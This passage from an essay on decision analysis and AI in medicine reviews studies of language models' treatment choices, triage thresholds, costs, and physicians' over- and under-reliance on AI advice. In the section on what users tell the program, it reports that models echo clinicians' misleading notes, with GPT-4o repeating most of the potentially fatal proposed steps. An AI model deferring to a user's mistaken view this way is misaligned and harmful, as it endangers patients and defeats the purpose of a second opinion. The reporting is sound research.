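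The score requires a diagnosis, so the result is not evidence about choosing treatments by expected utility. In the biopsy case, giving amphotericin immediately is the best of the four published strategies if the chance of fungus is above 28%, but it would score zero because it produces no diagnosis. A program that maximised this score would always test first, as the lung specialists did. Nori and colleagues use money as a stand-in for other burdens, such as invasiveness and delay. An open biopsy would therefore count against a program only by its price, and the score would not include the 1.5% of patients who die from the procedure.

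Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, did include decisions about care. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosing patients and managing their treatment. The tests included real emergency cases at three points, from triage to admission. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model's emergency diagnoses were correct or close 67% of the time, compared with 55% for physicians.

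Language models can recommend expensive care when they are used without a cost check. In *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, Cheng (2026) reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians'. In Microsoft's 2025 test, o3 alone also cost 2.6 times as much as the physicians, but less than they did once MAI-DxO made it account for prices. Spending therefore seems to depend a good deal on the instructions, which suggests that someone should state the trade-off instead of leaving it to the model.

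### Whether a model's choices fit its own probabilities

A language model that recommends a treatment has combined probabilities and preferences in some way. Two papers from 2026 tested whether language models do this as expected utility theory requires. Eric Horvitz co-wrote both, as well as the Microsoft benchmark and the 1989 paper on when to stop computing.

In May, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four model configurations cases from four diagnostic problems: structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. In one query, they asked for the probability that the patient had the disease. In a separate query, they asked the model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. If p is the stated probability, the expected costs of these choices are:

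- Diagnose: (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm
- Rule out: p × the cost of a missed disease
- Defer: the cost of deferring

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed disease and 0.5 for deferring. A consistent decision maker will rule the disease out when its probability is below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50% and defer in between. The researchers looked for the penalties that best explained all of a model's choices in a given problem, then counted how many choices agreed with the resulting rule. They also asked each model what penalties it used.

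| Model | Choices that fit the costs it reported | Choices that fit the inferred costs | Same, with its own probability in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

A doctor therefore shouldn't rely on a model's stated priorities. A model can score high in the middle column without good judgement, so that column is less reassuring than it looks. A model that always defers will fit perfectly if deferring carries no penalty, and some of these models deferred almost every time on some problems.

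The last column shows that the models became more decisive when the prompt included the probability each had already stated in another query, as if the penalty for deferring had risen. Repeating that probability should not change the decisions of someone who maximises expected utility. The researchers also predicted how much each model should gain from receiving the correct probability if its preferences stayed the same, but the actual gains had a weak negative correlation with the predictions (−0.26). These models did not keep beliefs and preferences separate in the way a decision tree does.

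The second paper, *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, July 2026), used a simpler decision and newer models. It asked 18 model configurations whether the patients in 1,248 written cases should go to an emergency department. With only two options, the inferred weights on the two kinds of error reduce to a single threshold probability. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, for example, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%.

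An earlier study had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of emergencies. The service reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini. The researchers found that this model could rank patients by urgency very well, so most of the failure seemed to come from where it drew the line. When they told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. (They could not test the service itself, which is no longer available in that version.)

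With no instructions, the 18 configurations used very different trade-offs. Most of the more capable ones moved close to the trade-off the researchers specified. Two Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough, and the smaller GPT and DeepSeek models barely moved with reasoning off or at its minimum. The May paper found more serious failures, in which the inferred costs moved away from the target. This happened in an eighth of the settings even for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

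The 48% figure is less precise than its sample of 64 emergencies suggests. Each case appears in 16 versions that vary details such as the patient's race and sex, so there were probably only four distinct emergencies. On a broader definition with 640 emergencies, GPT-5-mini recognised 42% by default, and stating the costs raised that share by roughly 30%, so the effect doesn't depend on those four cases.

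### Letting each part do what it does best

If language models are good at reading a case but unreliable at trading off outcomes, a doctor can have one draft the decision tree and leave the folding back to ordinary code. That code is very short. In the programming language Python, it could be:

```
def value(node):
    if node.kind == "outcome":
        return node.utility
    if node.kind == "chance":
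        return sum(p * value(branch) for p, branch in node.branches)
    return max(value(branch) for branch in node.branches)
```

A programmer can test this function once on a tree with a known answer, and hospitals can then use it for any tree small enough to solve this way. For the biopsy patient, the whole process might go like this:

1. The model reads the record and drafts a tree, with a source and a plausible range for every number.
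2. A lung specialist checks the structure. Is immediate amphotericin there? Can the doctors still do an open biopsy after a negative bronchoscopy?
3. The specialist checks the inputs, raising the chance of fungus from 20% because antibiotics have failed.
4. The code folds back the tree, then repeats the calculation across each range.
5. The doctor asks the patient about the burdens that could change the result, here the operation and the drug.

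Suppose the model makes a plausible mistake: it uses open biopsy's 95% detection rate for fungal infections for bronchoscopy as well, where the correct rate is 71.5%. At a 20% chance of fungus, the code then gives bronchoscopy an expected survival of 56.1% instead of 54.2%. Open biopsy's is 55.5%, so the code wrongly recommends bronchoscopy even though its arithmetic is correct.

Some automatic checks would miss this error. If the probability of fungal infection is set to zero, the tree should favour leaving treatment unchanged, and if it is set to 100%, the tree should favour immediate amphotericin. These tests would probably catch two swapped branches, but the tree with the wrong 95% passes both. Sensitivity analysis works better, provided it covers a wide enough range. Bronchoscopy ranks above open biopsy only if it detects more than about 87% of fungal infections, so the code can flag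 that detection rate for the specialist to look up.

In a close decision, however, almost every input can change the recommendation, and a long list of warnings doesn't help a busy doctor. It makes more sense to rank inputs by how much an error would hurt the patient. At a 20% chance of fungus, immediate treatment becomes the better choice if the operation kills 2.1% of patients instead of 1.5%, but using the wrong figure lowers survival by less than 0.1 points. The error about bronchoscopy lowers it by 1.3 points, or by 3.1 if the chance of fungus is 35%, so the specialist should check the bronchoscopy figure first.

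In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues tested a small part of this design by taking only the probability from the language model and applying a fixed threshold outside it. Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated (they did not match how often emergencies occurred), but a well-chosen threshold can compensate. If a missed emergency is five times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the correct threshold is 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%. Suppose a model gives a probability of 30% to patients of whom only 17% have an emergency. A hospital can then set the threshold at 30%, as long as the model still ranks sicker patients higher. The hospital needs a modest number of cases reviewed by its own doctors to find this threshold, and it should recheck the threshold from time to time in case the relationship between the model's probabilities and the actual rate of emergencies changes.

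This remedy is harder to apply to a tree with several stages. A threshold corrects one probability for one decision, but the biopsy tree has eight probabilities that feed into one another. The hospital would need reviewed cases for each probability, including cases that show what happened to patients after a negative biopsy.

People's capacity to check decision trees is also limited. A language model can draft a tree with hundreds of branches in a minute, but a specialist who spends one minute on each input would need hours to verify it. A smaller tree that somebody has checked may well be safer than a complete, unchecked one. For common problems, a hospital could have its specialists check a tree once and use the model only to fill in the numbers that differ from patient to patient.

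## How doctors and patients use computed advice

A correct recommendation helps a patient only if someone gives the program the right facts, judges whether the answer fits, and acts on it. A doctor with ten minutes per appointment has to do this with the same limited attention that made the calculation hard.

### Why decision analysis stayed out of the clinic

Health economists use decision trees routinely, but doctors rarely draw one for an individual patient. Casali and colleagues, a mostly Milan-based group of cancer doctors and researchers, point out that drawing a tree takes considerable time and the available software mainly serves economists. Doctors are also afraid of estimating probabilities. Trials report results for the average patient, so a doctor has to adjust them by judgement, which feels unscientific. Casali and colleagues find this fear paradoxical, because a doctor who picks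 a treatment has already relied on such guesses. They suggest estimating to the nearest 5%, except for very small probabilities.

Utilities cause a different problem. Casali and colleagues do not think it is hard to measure them with a standard gamble, but they doubt that any patient would agree to an amputation because it had the highest expected utility. They would rather show the patient a risk analysis, which gives the probability of each outcome and leaves the weighing to him. For the man with pneumonia, at a 20% chance of fungus, it might look like this:

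| | Open biopsy | Amphotericin now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survives the illness | 55.5% | 55.2% |
| Has chest surgery | 100% | 0% |
| Dies from the surgery | 1.5% | 0% |
| Gets amphotericin | 20% | 100% |

He can choose from this table without putting a number on his dread of surgery. However, he has to do the weighing in his head, which is manageable with four rows but not with twenty.

To spare doctors from starting with a blank page, Casali and colleagues drew template trees for six common decisions in cancer care:

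- whether to accept a lower chance of cure to keep an organ
- whether to add drugs before or after surgery
- whether to shrink a tumour before operating
- whether to treat now or watch and wait
- how to treat advanced cancer
- how closely to follow up a patient who may be cured

The template for drugs after surgery shows what a doctor can gain from one. Suppose a drug prevents 20% of relapses. A patient with a 50% risk of relapse gains 10 percentage points, but one with a 5% risk gains only 1. Casali and colleagues then add a branch for fatal side effects. If the drug kills 2% of patients, the first patient's chance of cure still rises, from 50% to 0.98 × 60 = 58.8%. The second patient's falls from 95% to 0.98 × 96 = 94.1%, so a guideline that recommends the drug for everyone would harm him. (This assumes that the drug prevents the same share of relapses in both patients, which Casali and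 colleagues call "far from a given".)

The templates don't supply the probabilities, and the paper doesn't test whether doctors who use them decide better. Casali and colleagues expect much of the benefit to come from teaching, since a doctor who has learned the method may reason better even without drawing a tree.

### Managing patients with a language model

Using a language model takes much less work from the doctor, who only has to describe the case. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) tested whether this kind of help improves decisions about what to do next, as opposed to diagnosis. Goh and colleagues gave 92 physicians an hour to work on up to five cases based on real patients, revealing the information in stages. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources.

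Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for those without it. They also took about two minutes longer per case than the other group, which took roughly eleven and a half minutes. The extra time explains little of the difference in scores. The length of the answers explains more, because graders gave points for good suggestions and took none away for bad ones, so a longer answer could earn more points. After adjusting for length, the advantage shrank from 6.5 points to 3.7. The two groups did about equally well in a separate rating of possible harm.

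GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as the physicians who used it. That comparison rests on only 25 answers from the model, so the physicians may have done better than the model or several points worse. In an earlier trial on diagnosis, physicians clearly failed to take full advantage of GPT-4. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 50 physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations.

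Specialised systems can help more. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a medical system that Google built on its Gemini model, using the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with AMIE's help and one without. Specialists who did not know which cardiologist had used AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. They preferred the assisted management plan in 46% of cases and the unassisted one in 30%. The cardiologists thought AMIE saved them time in half the cases and slowed them down in about a fifth.

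One of AMIE's mistakes shows why somebody still has to compare its output with the patient's chart. AMIE reported that two measurements of a patient's heart function contradicted each other, so one must be wrong. A cardiologist found that both were right. The patient had received a treatment between the two scans, but AMIE did not have the dates.

These studies scored decisions on paper, but Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured what happened to patients. They assigned 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without a language-model tool that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Expert reviewers were more likely to approve the treatment plans of officers who had the tool, and the median consultation took 11 minutes in both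 groups.

Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may therefore have a modest benefit. Failures were rare, so even good advice could not prevent many.

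The officers also left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert, and considered the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed it completely in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest. The experts thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28% of cases, although officers may sometimes have had good reasons that they didn't record in the notes.

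An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), was more encouraging. It found 12.7% fewer treatment errors, but the physicians who counted those errors agreed with each other only slightly better than chance. Individual patients have benefited. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer in Nairobi who says the tool helped her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

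### When the advice is wrong

Researchers can test how often doctors catch mistakes in computed advice by deliberately adding errors to it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate such advice critically. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians. About 70% of the physicians consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

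Participants given sound advice scored 84.9% and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases. If those errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared. The trial had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

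A doctor who agrees with a computer's wrong suggestion may have reached the same diagnosis independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors talk to simulated patients in 260 consultations. In about half, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the rest, it ran but the doctors couldn't see its suggestions. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time, compared with 39% for those who couldn't. Most of the agreement therefore came from cases in which doctors and the program made the same error independently, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis from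 62% to 75%, and made consultations 11% longer.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this ambiguity by recording each doctor's answer before showing the advice. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered 16 exam-style questions each, saw the answer of a program called CORA with the sources it cited, and could then change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The researchers also asked whether the sources seemed to support CORA's answer, and this judgement made a large difference:

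| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Checking the sources is sensible, because CORA was right more often when its sources supported its answer. But a doctor who relies on this check will rarely catch a wrong answer that comes with a convincing source. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random, so the questions with misleading sources may also have been harder.

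Wrong advice may do lasting damage when treatment is given in stages, where doctors rely on the patient's response to correct a bad start. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to treat a series of fictitious patients whom a program had labelled as more or less sensitive to a drug. Although all the patients were equally sensitive and the physicians could see the result of every treatment, they had trouble learning that the labels were wrong.

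### When doctors reject good advice

Physicians using CORA lost more right answers by ignoring its advice than by relying on it too much, although over-reliance gets most of the attention. The published counts show that they gave up 17 right answers when CORA was wrong, and failed to adopt 61 of CORA's right answers when they were wrong themselves. Copying CORA every time would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the physicians scored by using their judgement.

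Physicians can do worse than they would by copying CORA without being bad judges. They resisted wrong advice about 65% of the time and accepted right advice about 64% of the time. But when only one of the two was right, CORA was right in 171 cases and the physician in 48. Resisting 65% of the wrong advice kept 31 answers correct, so the physicians would have matched copying only if they had rejected no more than 31 of the 171 correct suggestions, or 18%. They rejected 36%. If a better program were right in 95% of such disagreements, a doctor who caught 65% of its errors could reject only about 3% of its correct advice before doing worse than copying it.

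The pattern seen on exam questions also appears in ordinary image reading. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 499 ear images on which clinicians initially disagreed with a program. They were right 96% of the time on the 395 images where they accepted its diagnosis, and 32% of the time where they overruled it. Doctors may still do better in a clinic than on exam questions, because they know things about the patient that the program doesn't.

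Experience helps doctors resist wrong advice but can make them more likely to reject correct advice. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that experts are less likely to follow wrong advice. According to Medical Economics, highly trained experts are the most inclined to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. In the ear study, professors accepted the program's diagnosis less often than senior residents did, and they were wrong in 15 of the 26 cases in which they overruled it.

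### What users tell the program

When a doctor asks a language model for a second opinion, the model may repeat the doctor's own view. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave language models 61 difficult published cases, first without a clinician's notes and then with them. They told the models to do their own analysis despite the notes. When an expert's notes included the right diagnosis, models listed it more often, by 20 percentage points on average. When misleading notes left it out, models listed it 5 points less often on average, and GPT-4o listed it 30 points less often.

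The misleading notes also proposed next steps, some of which independent clinicians thought could kill the patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these potentially fatal steps, while Gemini 3 Pro at a high reasoning setting repeated 11%. Lopez and colleagues found that asking the same question 20 times and keeping only recommendations that appeared in more than half the answers cut the average repetition rate for such steps from 32% to 5%. A doctor can also leave his own theory out of the case description until the model has answered.

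Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) warn in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* that a patient who emphasises a favourite explanation may steer a chatbot towards it.

Patients may make too little use of computed advice. The 2025 preprint *Bounded Rationality in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making* models patients who have cognitive biases and can ask an AI health assistant whether to see a doctor. In the model, they underuse the assistant, so some high-risk patients stay at home and some low-risk patients make unnecessary visits. They also respond mainly to the cost of getting care rather than to their risk.

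An invented example shows how the cost of a visit can determine whether patients go, regardless of their risk. Suppose seeing a doctor is worth 100 points to someone with a serious disease and nothing to anyone else. A visit is then worth 1 point to a patient with a 1% risk and 20 points to one with a 20% risk. If it costs 5 points in money and trouble, only the second patient should go. Now suppose both patients act as if their risks were 8% and 12%. Both will go if a visit costs 5 points, and neither will if it costs 15, although the second patient still should. For these patients, lowering the cost of a visit would change more than improving the estimate of risk. The preprint presents a model, so it shows what would follow from certain biases, not how many real patients behave this way.

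### Checking advice without redoing it

A doctor cannot repeat a long calculation, but can use a half-page summary to check whether the calculation omits an option, which two or three inputs decide the result, how far ahead the best option is, and what value of each input would reverse the recommendation.

In the invented two-year example, the slow drug is the better start by 4.8 points, equivalent to about five weeks of severe disease on the relief drug. Changing one input at a time gives these limits:

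| Input | Value used | Relief drug is the better start if the value is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worth of the first year on the slow drug | 30 points | 25.2 points |
| Chance that the slow drug makes severe disease mild | 50% | 42% |
| Worth of ending the second year with mild disease | 40 points | 25 points |

The doctor can use this table without folding back a decision tree. The patient can say how badly the side effects would affect him, and the doctor can consider whether patients like him respond as often as the patients in the trials did. The last row depends on what the patient hopes to do in later years.

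Each limit holds only if the other inputs are right. If the first year is worth 27 points and the chance of improvement is 45%, neither value is below its limit, yet together they make the relief drug better by 1.3 points. When several inputs are near their limits, the doctor should ask for a new calculation.

The table doesn't show whether an option is missing, such as a lower dose of the slow drug. The doctor should therefore write down the options before looking at the program's list, and then compare the two.

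None of the trials above tested a summary like this. One likely advantage over CORA's citations is that the doctor has to consider the patient rather than whether an answer looks well supported.

### Who makes the final decision

Chen and Gale (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Prescribe Cancer Drugs and Perform Other Tasks*, propose that oncologists treat a program much as they would a junior colleague, asking which tasks to keep from it, which it does better than they do, and how it should report to them. The program would check drug stocks, search records for drugs likely to harm the patient, compare the outcomes of similar patients, and suggest a prescription. The oncologist would accept, change or reject the suggestion, and the program would then enter the order. Chen and Gale would not let it announce treatment decisions to patients.

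The "limited bandwidth of the human mind" is part of the case for computing prescriptions and having doctors review them, but reviewing a prescription takes bandwidth too. If an oncologist cannot weigh all the variables behind a proposal, it is hard to see how he can tell a good one from a plausible bad one. His approval may then be only nominal, and he would still be blamed for errors he had no real chance of catching. The problem could get worse over time if doctors who seldom decide unaided lose the skill to notice mistakes.

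Doctors already act on work they cannot check. Few could repeat a laboratory's blood analysis, but they trust it because the laboratory knows its error rate. A hospital can measure how often a program's probabilities are right and trust them on the same grounds. An error rate isn't enough to justify trusting the whole recommendation, because the recommendation also includes a judgement about what matters to the patient, which the error rate doesn't cover.

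Another reply is that the oncologist reviewing the advice needs to understand only the parts that he or the patient knows better than the program. He would be responsible for the facts of the case, the list of options and the patient's wishes, and the hospital would be responsible for the software and its probabilities. This division seems the fairest, but it works only if the program shows its inputs. An oncologist who receives just a drug's name and a fluent paragraph can check only whether the advice sounds right.

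Doctors could also record their own plan before seeing the program's and look more closely only when the two differ, although this would miss errors that both make. In the ear study, clinicians and the program agreed on about 62% of the images, which would have left about 38% for a closer look.

A hospital can test whether its doctors really check the advice they approve by doing what the researchers in Pakistan did. It can mix known errors with sound advice in practice cases, then count how many errors the doctors catch and how much sound advice they reject.
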